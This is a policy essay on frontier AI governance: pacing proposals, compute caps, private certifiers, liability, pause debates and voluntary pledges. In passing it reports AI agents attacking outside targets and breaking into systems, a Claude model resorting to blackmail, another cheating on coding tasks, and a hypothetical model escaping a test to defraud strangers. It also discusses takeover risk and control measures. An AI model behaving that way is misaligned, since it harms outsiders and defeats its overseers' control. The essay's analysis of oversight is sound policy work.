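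There is also no agreed way to measure whether a company meets such a limit. Anthropic concedes that a mature field of independent evaluation doesn't exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluations and audits central to OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law also rely on methods that nobody has yet developed. Those methods have to be developed before companies can carry out the duties that depend on them.

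Aviation regulators could also learn from crashes, each of which killed hundreds of people at most. Rules that tighten only after dangers appear work only if society can survive the early accidents. Amodei notes that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyberattacks, because the attacker has a strong advantage and the catastrophe could be far larger. This is one reason he thinks governments may soon need more than the aviation model.

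Unlike a parked aeroplane, a model can also do damage before anyone releases it. Thieves can copy it, or its developer can use it to build a stronger one. In June, Anthropic wanted developers to report on models they used internally, but the powers it described for blocking models covered deployment but not training.

### A letter from 1,224 employees

In late July 2026, employees of frontier developers published an open letter warning that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" this work. Mowshowitz reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and counts 1,224 signatures.

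The signatories did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They also did not say which tools they meant, what should trigger their use, or how likely a catastrophe was. Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, thinks this let people sign even if they disagreed about whether it was time to slow down. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that developers had to coordinate a slowdown for humanity to survive. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one.

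In an early count based on LinkedIn staff numbers, signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Those shares are too small to show what most employees think. The signatories' seniority is more significant, as they included Amodei; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Anca Dragan, Google DeepMind's vice-president for AI safety and alignment. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, but xAI did not.

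Nate Soares of MIRI thought the statement was too mild. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once, and the engineers would look bad if they opened a joint statement by praising better commutes. Mowshowitz also wanted stronger wording but thinks it would have drawn fewer signatures.

### From testing to pacing

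In September, Amodei went further than the letter he had signed. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) calls for slowing the growth of capabilities now. It was prompted by faster AI-led research and an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets.

By pacing he means taking enough time to make each model safe and having outside evaluators confirm that it is, rather than halting training. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about how a capable agent might misbehave. Researchers can learn a lot from today's models, so he believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

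Under his plan, developers would admit embedded evaluators, democratic governments and their companies would agree on limits to the pace of development, and those governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Companies can't easily set the limits by themselves, because some forms of coordination among rivals raise legal problems and, Amodei says, will need government support.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, turns the plan into five principles for legislation. On each point they go beyond the June framework:

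| Subject | June framework | November principles |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Report every six months; test summary with major releases | Assessment whenever training or internal use of a new frontier model begins |
| Testing | Evaluator reviews the developer's assessment; government may block or deter release | Government or licensed bodies test models; government may block release, internal use and training |
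| Evaluators' access | Most capable models, unredacted reports, answers to questions | Roughly the access of an employee |
| AI-led AI research | One of four risks to test for | Waiting period of 60 to 90 days |
| Pace of the industry | No limit | No training or deployment above set capability levels unless safety and security keep up |

The first two principles would let the government intervene while a model was still inside the company, which addresses the difference between a model and a parked aeroplane. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Amodei's condition that officials follow a well-defined process, so that they can't make secret or arbitrary decisions. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, doubts in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that any process can avoid contested judgement calls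 while the science of risk assessment is so weak. Lifland still wants the government to have the power to intervene, because the alternative is to trust companies to judge their own risks.

Embedded evaluators would check whether a company's safety practices work as the company says they do, much as supervisors do inside some banks. The other principles depend on these evaluators because a regulator outside the company can see which models it sells but not which ones its researchers use.

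The fourth principle concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. This ranges from mundane jobs that developers have given AI for years, such as writing code to filter data, to a model building its successor without human involvement. Amodei considers the latter dangerous and thinks it may soon be possible. He proposes to set the limit with a waiting period. For the first 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer.

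A fixed wait becomes stricter as progress speeds up. If models' usefulness for research doubles every year, a model that is 90 days old is about 16% less useful than the newest one. If it doubles every 90 days, the older model is only half as useful. The rule therefore constrains developers little when AI-led research is slow and a lot when it is fast, without anyone having to decide which is happening. This should also make the rule easier for sceptics to accept, since the wait will do companies little harm if the sceptics are right. Scientific American quotes one of them, Mark Riedl, a computing professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who says the big companies have boarded a recursive self-improvement "hype train".

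Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying voluntarily would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These are the middle values of wide ranges, and the estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that it applies to every small improvement. Amodei's rule covers only significantly more capable models, so a developer might avoid it by improving in small steps.

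The fifth principle is in effect a conditional pause. The government sets a capability level in advance, and a developer that reaches it must stop until its safety and security measures are adequate for that level. More people can support this than an immediate pause, because nobody has to give up anything until the danger arrives. Researchers also get to study more capable models before the pause begins, and the evidence that triggers it should make people more willing to maintain it.

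The drawback of a conditional pause is that somebody has to recognise the trigger. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes the ability to make AI safe, the ability to evaluate its risks and the ability to restrain its development. A conditional pause makes restraint depend on evaluation, so it never starts if the evaluators miss the danger.

Even with perfect evaluators, developers might fail to stop in time. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares the policy to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. The driver may know exactly where the edge is and still go over because the brakes are weaker than expected. Other companies and countries also have little reason to believe a promise to stop later, whereas stopping now would be convincing because it would require a sacrifice.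 A government could leave more room to stop by setting the threshold well below the dangerous level, but the pause would then lose some of its advantage over an immediate one.

### Limits on computing power

The AI Futures Project would begin by limiting the resources that go into AI research, which doesn't require anyone to judge how dangerous the results are. Its August proposals start with a temporary pause, during which the government could require companies to spend all their computing power running existing models for customers. Companies could then keep earning money while frontier training stopped.

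The government could then allow some research under one of two rules. Under the first, at least 70% of a company's computing power would serve customers and 25% would go to safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Under the second, companies could use only models at least nine months old for AI research. Eventually the government might replace these rules with a limit on risk, such as the 1% per month mentioned earlier, with independent assessors estimating the risk. In August the project considered a risk limit the best regime in theory, but also the hardest to run well and the easiest for a hostile government to abuse.

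Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, so the project proposes that companies publish what they do with the 25%. A company that used this share to improve its models would then pay the full cost and give the results to its competitors. But if companies had to publish everything, they might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them. The project suggests starting with a share of about 5%, with approved exceptions to publication, and raising the share once the arrangement works.

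Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed a newer version in November. Companies would log every computing job, independent auditors would verify the totals, and at most 15% of computing could go towards more capable models, compared with a starting share of 64% in their illustration. They roughly estimate that a cap from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", the point where AI-led research makes progress extremely fast. They doubt that a year is enough to prevent an AI takeover and would use it to put a more durable regime in place.

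A cap applies equally to every company, so favouritism would be easier to spot than it would be in a judgement about risk. But a company could game the cap by buying training data that a customer had generated with the company's models, or by training on records of customers' conversations, and counting the computing power used to generate the data as customer service. The project would forbid both. A constant cap also gains most of its time while models are fairly weak, but time is more useful later, when the risk is higher and the models can help with safety research.

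In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) would combine limits on resources, safety tests that a developer must pass before continuing, and limits on the speed of progress. Leicht also separates pacing from safety regulation. Someone who opposes detailed safety rules might still want slower progress, because it gives society time to adapt and makes a drastic government takeover of the industry less likely.

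A slowdown in the United States alone would use up some of its lead over China. The AI Futures Project puts that lead at about four to eight months, but thinks China would need roughly a year to catch up if American developers stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. Scher and colleagues estimated six months. Amodei would protect the lead with export controls on chips, blocks on China's remote use of datacentres and better security against theft. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than any of these leads. He thinks it would therefore probably require an agreement with China.

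### Building capacity before using it

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock want governments to build the ability to regulate AI now and decide later how strictly to use it. They assume that transformative AI could arrive within about ten years, that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, and that it will eventually need some regulation, though nobody knows what kind. Their most important premise is that capable institutions take a long time to build, so a government that waits until it is more certain may have no time left to prepare.

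They reject leaving the matter to the market, because companies don't bear the full consequences of harm to national security or democracy. They also reject strict precautionary rules, because governments don't understand the risks well enough to be sure what to restrict, and developers may move abroad. They would instead give governments power to collect information, protect whistleblowers, share intelligence with allies, and let agencies update legal definitions without a new statute. They say this would cost taxpayers money but burden companies very little. That is plausible for hiring experts, but less so for mandatory testing before release, which they also propose and which could delay a product.

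The employees' letter rests on similar reasoning. Leicht also argues for preparation because alarmed politicians who have no good method ready will use a crude one, such as shutting down a laboratory or banning new models. The AI Futures Project wants trials now, for example by requiring companies to spend 5 to 20% of their computing power on published safety research. A prepared government still has to decide when to act. Winter and Bullock advise against heavy regulation until the need becomes clear, whereas Amodei believes it already has.

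### Whether graduated rules arrive in time

Amodei's own proposals show how hard it is to time legislation. In June he warned against acting ahead of the evidence and wanted the government to be able to block releases. By the end of November he wanted it to be able to block training and limit the pace of the whole industry. Congress had enacted neither set of rules. If a proposal can become too weak in less than six months, and Congress can take several years to act, laws written only after a danger appears will usually be late.

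Congress could reduce the delay by writing the later steps into the first statute. The statute could let an agency lengthen the waiting period, or it could set a threshold at which a conditional pause begins automatically. Congress would still have to pass that statute in time, and an agency that can tighten rules quickly needs some of the discretion that Anthropic's June safeguards would remove.

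Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks people worry too much about getting the rules exactly right, because regulating too little could do so much more harm than regulating too much. Suppose that introducing a strict rule a year early loses 1 unit of benefits, that a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm, and that the chance of one that year is 5%. A rule that halves the risk would prevent 25 units of expected harm, but a badly aimed rule that removes only 1% of the risk would prevent just 0.5, less than the benefits lost, so waiting would be better.

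Amodei's case against early rules therefore depends on the rules being very badly aimed. Grace answers that bad regulation mostly slows developers down, which is useful in itself. This answer justifies a cap on computing power, but not a detailed checklist that occupies safety staff without slowing training.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to a more basic assumption, Amodei's claim that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small". He complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he considers even Anthropic's practices, which Amodei hopes other companies will copy, woefully inadequate. He does agree with Amodei that a federal law should leave states free to go further and should not weaken injured people's right to sue.

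Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. Until then, he considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause research as soon as possible, try hard to reach an agreement with China, and resume slowly only if China seemed determined to race anyway.

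## The case for relying mainly on other levers

Amodei and Lifland disagree about how far the government should slow developers down, but both would give it more power over them. Many people think this is a mistake, for different reasons. Some think private certifiers or courts would do the job better. Others fear that a pause would make AI more dangerous, or that officials would abuse the power to impose one, and some don't believe the danger calls for special rules. Their proposals can conflict. For example, Dean Ball's plan for private certification would protect developers from many of the lawsuits that supporters of liability rely on.

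### What regulators don't know

A law about frontier AI has to define what it covers, and changes in the technology keep making the definitions outdated. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that many early thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models, which owed much of their ability to further training after the main run. Developers also adjust their models almost weekly, so it is often unclear where one model ends and the next begins. He would therefore regulate companies rather than models.

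Ball doubts that a government agency could keep up even with well-written rules. Overseeing AI will probably require heavy use of AI, and agencies tend to adopt technology late. Congress may also give the agency too little money. He cites the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on AI chips. Although the controls often had support from both parties, in 2025 the bureau was using outdated computer systems and faced a possible budget cut. He worries less about hiring, since the British and American AI safety institutes managed to recruit able staff.

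His other objection, a political one, is that an agency with broad authority over AI would give every group that AI threatens a single place to ask for protection. People usually worry that companies will influence their own regulator, but Ball also expects pressure from schools, hospitals, banks, lawyers and the media. Lawyers, for example, might ask for a rule requiring a licensed lawyer to review any legal advice an AI gives. Whatever its merits, such a rule has nothing to do with preventing catastrophe, and Ball wants elected legislators to decide on it openly.

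This objection is strong against an agency that regulates AI in general, but weaker against one with few duties. Under Anthropic's June framework, officials could act only on four dangers, so a lawyers' association would have little to lobby them for. Legislators might widen the list later, but they can already protect lawyers without creating an AI agency. Ball concedes that interest groups will seek protection under any form of regulation.

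In *Law Proofing the Future*, law professor Dickinson (2026) argues that judges should apply the existing law of fraud, injury and contract to AI case by case, with almost no rules written specifically for AI. He thinks societies respond to each new technology, from the printing press to video games, with wonder, then fear, then hasty legislation. The resulting rules are hard to update, because agencies have to follow slow procedures and defend every change in court. Many agencies stop trying and issue informal guidance instead, which is harder for the public to scrutinise.

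That works best for harms that are frequent and fairly small. Two of Dickinson's examples are deepfakes and defamation by chatbots, and judges will see enough of both to correct an early mistake in a later case. They can't learn from a series of catastrophes in the same way.

Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, suggests a milder remedy for outdated rules. Statutes would expire unless legislators renewed them, and would fund research into whether they worked. Frazier, who runs an AI and law programme at the University of Texas, complains that legislators in Utah and Washington want AI companions to remind users as often as every hour that they are using AI, though nobody knows whether the reminders help. He would leave most AI alone and regulate only proven risks at the frontier, which is close to Amodei's position in June. With expiry dates, however,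 a deadlocked legislature could let a useful rule lapse.

### Private certifiers with a public licence

Ball's alternative is to have private organisations do the technical work while the government supervises them. It has five steps:

1. A legislature creates a commission, made up of the heads of expert agencies and outside appointees. The commission licenses private certifiers that have the necessary skills and are independent of the industry.
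2. Each certifier publishes its own standards for safety and security.
3. Developers decide whether to seek certification, and from whom. The certifier audits each of its clients once a year.
4. While a developer is certified, nobody can sue it in tort (the law of wrongful injury) for harm that users cause by misusing its models.
5. A certifier can withdraw a developer's certificate, and the commission can withdraw a certifier's licence.

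A developer loses the protection by acting recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. The protection also doesn't cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as when a model escapes from an internal test and defrauds strangers. Ball offers a variant that removes or weakens it when the damage exceeds a set amount, perhaps $500 million, or when too many people die.

Under Ball's proposal, the government would keep the power to license, investigate and close down certifiers. The commission could not make broad rules, because politicians might use them for other purposes. The commission also could not block the release of a model.

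Ball expects private certifiers to adopt new methods, including audits by AI agents, faster than an agency would, and thinks philanthropists would help pay for them. Developers might also trust a neutral private body with sensitive findings that they would hide from a regulator. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry organisation, already arranges some sharing of this kind.

Competition among certifiers could also favour the most lenient one. To guard against this, Ball proposes that when the commission closes a certifier, all its clients lose their protection from lawsuits. Suppose two developers choose a lax certifier and one releases a poorly checked model that causes major harm. If the commission then closes the certifier, the other developer can be sued too. That risk gives developers a reason to choose a stricter certifier from the start.

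That reason is stronger the more likely the commission is to act. If the lax certifier saves a developer $30 million a year, and losing protection would cost $1 billion, the strict certifier is the better choice only if the yearly chance of the commission closing the lax one is above 3%. A commission might hesitate to do so, because closing a certifier would expose several large companies to lawsuits at once, including some that had done nothing wrong.

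A more serious weakness is that developers don't have to join. Ball takes the idea of competing private regulators from Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, but in their version every company must choose one. He makes joining voluntary so that the scheme has to attract developers who could otherwise stay under ordinary liability. Developers will then join only if they fear lawsuits more than they dislike audits, and the reckless ones may not. If joining were compulsory, the scheme would look much like the system of licensed evaluators that Amodei would accept, and it would be a form of political intervention.

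### Making developers pay for harm

Liability could make developers careful without anyone writing detailed rules. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and lowers the chance of a $5 billion accident by one percentage point. It prevents $50 million of expected harm, so a developer that would have to pay for the accident should take the precaution. The developer makes this calculation itself, using knowledge of its models that no regulator has.

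American courts sometimes make a similar comparison when deciding whether a company was negligent. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Going without one was common practice, but the court compared the cost of a radio with the value of the lost cargo and found a breach of the duty of care. By the same reasoning, a developer can't excuse itself by showing that its rivals were equally careless. Kierans and colleagues conclude that voluntary standards, such as the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, may already have some legal force, because courts can use them to decide what reasonable care requires.

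The incentive weakens when damages exceed what the company can pay. If the developer in the example is worth only $500 million, the accident can't cost it more than that, so the precaution saves it $5 million on average. The developer won't spend $10 million on the precaution, even though doing so would prevent $50 million in expected harm.

Insurance could restore the incentive. An insurer covering the full $5 billion could charge about $50 million less if the developer took the precaution. But a company worth $500 million has little reason to buy that much cover, since other people would bear most of an uninsured loss. So a government would have to require the insurance, and insurers would have to be willing to sell it. Ball recalls that in the 1980s American liability law had become so unpredictable that makers of vaccines and aeroplanes, among others, could not afford insurance and sometimes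 could not find it.

A nuclear accident could cause more damage than the industry can insure. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps American operators' liability for a radiological accident at the maximum insurance available to them. This should get money to victims quickly, but Kierans and colleagues point out that a cap on liability doesn't reduce the danger itself. The United States has never relied on liability alone to make reactors safe, and also licenses and inspects them.

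Nobody could sue after human extinction, so courts would have to act earlier, by charging developers extra for small accidents that could have become catastrophes. If there were 1,000 such accidents for every catastrophe that did $1 trillion of damage, an extra $1 billion for each accident would cover the expected loss. With only ten, the extra charge would have to be $100 billion each, which few developers could pay. The method therefore works only if there are many small accidents first, and an AI that hid its intentions might not cause any.

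Ball opposes making developers liable for users' misuse, even when the developers could pay. A phone company isn't liable when someone uses a phone to commit fraud, and he expects AI to become just as basic to the economy. He imagines a world where humans still have the minds of apes, until someone finds and starts selling spring water that gives people full intelligence. If the seller were liable for everything anyone did with that intelligence, nobody would stay in the business for long.

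He also expects victims to sue the richest company involved, which may not be the one most at fault. Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese start-up, used models from Alibaba and Anthropic, and he thinks Anthropic would be the easiest to sue if Manus caused harm. Only about half the compensation in American tort cases reaches victims, compared with 85% in the government's scheme for vaccine injuries.

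The comparison with phone companies has limits, because a phone company has little control over what callers say, whereas AI developers already train models to refuse dangerous requests and monitor how people use them. Kierans and colleagues prefer the nuclear precedent, under which operators are liable for harm caused by outsiders if the operators' security was inadequate. A legislature could also limit developers' liability to a few extreme kinds of misuse, such as help with biological weapons.

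Making liability strong enough would therefore require political action too. Courts can develop negligence law on their own, but compulsory insurance would need a statute, and legislators may be no quicker to pass one than to pass a safety law. The European Union abandoned a proposed directive on AI liability in early 2025.

### How a pause could backfire

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt the construction of datacentres. Leicht argues in *Press Play To Continue* that even people who care only about catastrophic risk should oppose such a pause. He has also proposed ways to pace AI development, so he doesn't object to every kind of slowdown.

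Leicht first argues that the AI industry has a lucky combination of features, which he doubts would survive if a pause wrecked the industry and somebody later rebuilt it. Frontier AI depends on huge datacentres that governments can easily find. Several private companies lead the field, so neither one government nor one monopolist controls it, and democracies control most of the supply chain.

Leicht's main argument is that the pause politicians would actually pass would probably be a national ban, with a treaty left for later. Supporters of a pause include people worried about jobs, the environment and the power of technology companies, and most of these groups have more political weight than those worried about extinction. They could agree on a popular national ban before the next presidential primaries, whereas a treaty would take much longer. Under such a ban, chips, money and researchers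 would gather abroad, perhaps beyond the reach of any democracy. Even a nearly worldwide treaty could fail if one country stayed out and let developers work there.

He also doubts that an extreme proposal would make moderate ones look more reasonable. Senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected the whole idea of the bill within hours, in attacks that included the words "idiocy" and "China First". Moderate Democrats did not offer a gentler version.

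A pause could also let computing power build up and cause a sudden jump in capability afterwards, a problem known as a compute overhang. Suppose a government bans large training runs for three years, and each year the stock of chips doubles and training methods become three times as efficient. When the ban ends, developers have eight times as many chips and need only a twenty-seventh of the computing power to reach a given level of capability, so they have 216 times as much effective computing power as before.

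The size of the jump depends on what the pause covers. It falls from 216 to 27 if the government also stops the growth in chips, and to 1 if nobody improves training methods either. That is one reason MIRI's draft treaty restricts both hardware and research. A government could also end a pause gradually, by raising the permitted size of training runs in steps.

Defenders of a pause have replied to Leicht on each of these points. They say he treats a pause like shuffling a deck and drawing a new hand, when its purpose is to gain time for safety research and better institutions. They also disagree with his view of the present situation, because they think competition between several companies drives the race. And they think a compute overhang matters much less than the acceleration that would come from letting AI take over AI research.

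They also doubt that the United States would pause alone, because the national security establishment would oppose it and the president would either veto the bill or negotiate an international pause. The bill would also ban exports of American AI chips to countries without similar protections. In any case, opposition to AI is growing whether or not people who fear extinction take part, so those people might as well join and try to influence its demands.

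Leicht answers that such influence would have to be very precise. People worried about extinction would need enough power to get a pause through Congress and enough control over the details to delay its start until other countries joined. He thinks they are more likely to have some influence over the slogan and very little over the bill's text. The export ban also does not address chips already abroad or supply chains that might move there over time.

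Leicht makes the stronger case on a ban on building datacentres in the United States alone. Estimates by Scher and colleagues and by the AI Futures Project suggest that Chinese developers would catch up within about a year if American ones stopped work completely. But a bill that took effect only when other major countries adopted similar limits would largely avoid this problem. His case is therefore mostly a warning about how a pause might become law, and is weaker against a treaty that countries had already agreed.

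Opponents also question whether a pause would help even if it held. *Misaligned incentives in pause scenarios* argues that a plan to do the necessary science during a pause would fail. A reader objected that the pause would apply only to the few organisations with large numbers of advanced chips, while existing AI systems would keep running. Researchers could still study those systems, though they would not learn how more capable models behave.

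Leicht would start with transparency, incident reports and whistleblower protection, then build a market for independent assessors, and then pass narrow laws to fix the problems they find. His critics ask what happens if the assessors find that no narrow law is enough. Somebody would need to have prepared a pause by then, which Winter and Bullock's idea of building capacity early would allow.

### When a government punishes caution

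A government that has the power to stop a dangerous model can also use it to threaten a company for other reasons. In 2026, the US government clashed with Anthropic because the company's contracts did not allow its model Claude to be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the main dates from a later court opinion. On 24 February, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, gave Amodei three days to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth declared the use of Claude in the Pentagon's systems a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

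President Donald Trump banned Anthropic across the government, not only in the military, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Anthropic says Hegseth's designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Hegseth had issued the two designations under different laws, and the courts reached opposite conclusions about them. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and blocked both wider bans. According to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*, she ruled that the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for protected speech. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found no retaliation and took seriously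 Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling would leave companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

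The Pentagon can reasonably choose its own software, and a commander may not want a tool that could refuse an order. But that doesn't justify barring a contractor from using Claude in unrelated civilian work. With that ban, the government used its power to make a developer less cautious, as people who distrust political intervention would predict.

Blocking AI safety laws would not have prevented this, because Hegseth used laws on government purchasing, including the 2018 law at issue in the appeals court. But a safety law could give a hostile official much more power. Anthropic could keep selling Claude to civilian customers during the dispute, whereas an official who could withhold approval for a model might cut off those customers too. The limits in Anthropic's June framework, including court approval and equal treatment of similar models, would make this harder, but judges may still defer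 to officials who cite national security.

The tools for enforcing a ban carry a similar risk. Ball considers a proposal for chips that check the computations they run for misuse. He thinks these chips would contain a security hole required by law and might let the government watch everything people did with them. Chinese hackers recently broke into American telephone networks partly through access the law had required for police wiretaps.

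In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose argued that a worldwide pause would need institutions powerful enough to create an unacceptable risk of permanent global tyranny. This objection would be hardest to answer if training became so cheap that inspectors had to monitor ordinary computers as well as datacentres.

### Whether the danger justifies special rules

Some critics reject the premise behind all of these measures. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The three critics founded Mechanize, which aims to automate work with AI, so they have a commercial interest in the question.

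Barnett and colleagues' central complaint is that nobody can test Yudkowsky and Soares's theory that AI models have alien motives. Yudkowsky and Soares count a model's bad behavior as evidence for the theory, but when a model behaves well, they say it was trained to seem friendly and may have other motives. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. The cookies are consistent with a murder plot, but nobody should believe in one without specific evidence.

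Barnett and colleagues also dispute the evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares offer, which includes a Claude model that resorted to blackmail, another that cheated on coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok praising Hitler's ideas. They call this behaviour recognisably human, and rare. A reader replied that human motives could be just as dangerous, since a selfish person with superhuman intelligence might also cause a disaster. This reply seems right, because people's survival would depend on a powerful AI's goals and whether anyone could stop it, however human its motives were.

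Like Kraus, Barnett and colleagues reject the comparison between AI training and evolution, but for a different reason. Evolution could act only through genes, which hold far less information than a brain and none of what a person learns in life. AI training directly adjusts every number in a model. They consider training closer to bringing up a child, and a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

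The analogy with upbringing supports some optimism about ordinary behaviour, but less about rare situations, because parents can't test how a child would use absolute power, and children from strict homes sometimes rebel.

Barnett and colleagues agree with Kraus that AI abilities will probably grow gradually. They expect AI systems to pass through a stage where, like Microsoft today, they are too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but not powerful enough to take over the world. They point out that OpenAI's models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 without any grand solution to alignment, as OpenAI released models, saw what went wrong and corrected it.

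This process depends on developers finding faults and taking the time to fix them, and binding rules are meant to ensure that they do. It also fixes faults only after they appear. OpenAI could learn from its agents' attacks on outside targets because the damage was limited. Misuse needs a separate solution, since a terrorist could use a perfectly obedient model to design a pathogen. The Mechanize essay is therefore a much better argument against a ban on superintelligence than against mandatory tests for dangerous abilities.

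The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, whose premise is that AI will transform society as electricity did, without becoming a superintelligence that escapes human control. They argue that society will have time to adapt, because after a method is invented, companies still have to build products around it and people have to reorganise their work, which may take decades.

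"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, favours making society resilient over restricting who can build powerful models. One reason is that a model often can't tell whether a request is harmful. The same persuasive email could be advertising or part of a fraud, so the paper recommends relying more on email filters and other protections outside the model.

Slow adoption in the wider economy is less reassuring about the dangers Amodei lists. Developers can use a new model for AI research as soon as it is trained, and criminals don't have to wait for a hospital or bank to reorganise its work. Defences outside the model also take time. A software company may be able to repair a flaw within days, but a new pathogen could spread around the world before anyone had a vaccine.

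## Whether companies hold back without legal force

Barnett and colleagues expect developers to find faults in their models and take the time to fix them. Developers have made promises of that kind since 2023, with no penalty for breaking them, and enough time has passed to check whether they kept the earliest ones. If companies kept their promises even when doing so hurt their business, binding law would look less necessary.

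### What became of the early pledges

In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Among other things, they promised to have outsiders test their models before release and to protect model weights from theft. Nine more companies had signed by the summer of 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a partly different group of sixteen companies went further. Each promised to publish a safety framework, to state what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

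*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the sixteen companies that had signed the White House pledges. The researchers turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and gave points for what each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero on it.

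These scores measure disclosure, which is only a rough guide to conduct. A company gets no points for excellent security that it doesn't disclose, and it has good reason not to tell thieves how its defences work. Some signatories, such as Adobe, don't train frontier models, which may lower the average. But a pledge that outsiders can't check does little to reassure a rival deciding whether to be careful too.

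In July 2023, OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on controlling superintelligent AI. It dissolved the team responsible in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that share.

Companies have also rewritten their own frameworks, sometimes to make them stricter. In May 2025, Anthropic put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 before it had established that its rules required them. But companies have weakened their most demanding promises. OpenAI announced in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, although it would say so publicly and first check that this didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. Anthropic promised in its original 2023 framework to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models, but in February 2026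 it dropped the promise to do this alone. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

Both companies gave competition as a reason for weakening a promise, as the race model predicts. California's law would not have stopped either change, because it lets developers rewrite their frameworks.

### The White House accord

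Federal policy gave companies little reason to expect binding rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reports that in January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to end the Biden administration's measures on advanced AI. In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems. On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI.

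Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. On 3 December the White House published dates for them, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| What the accord calls for | Dates announced on 3 December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and keep it from hacking systems in unintended ways | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
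| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent board committee that oversees the rest | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

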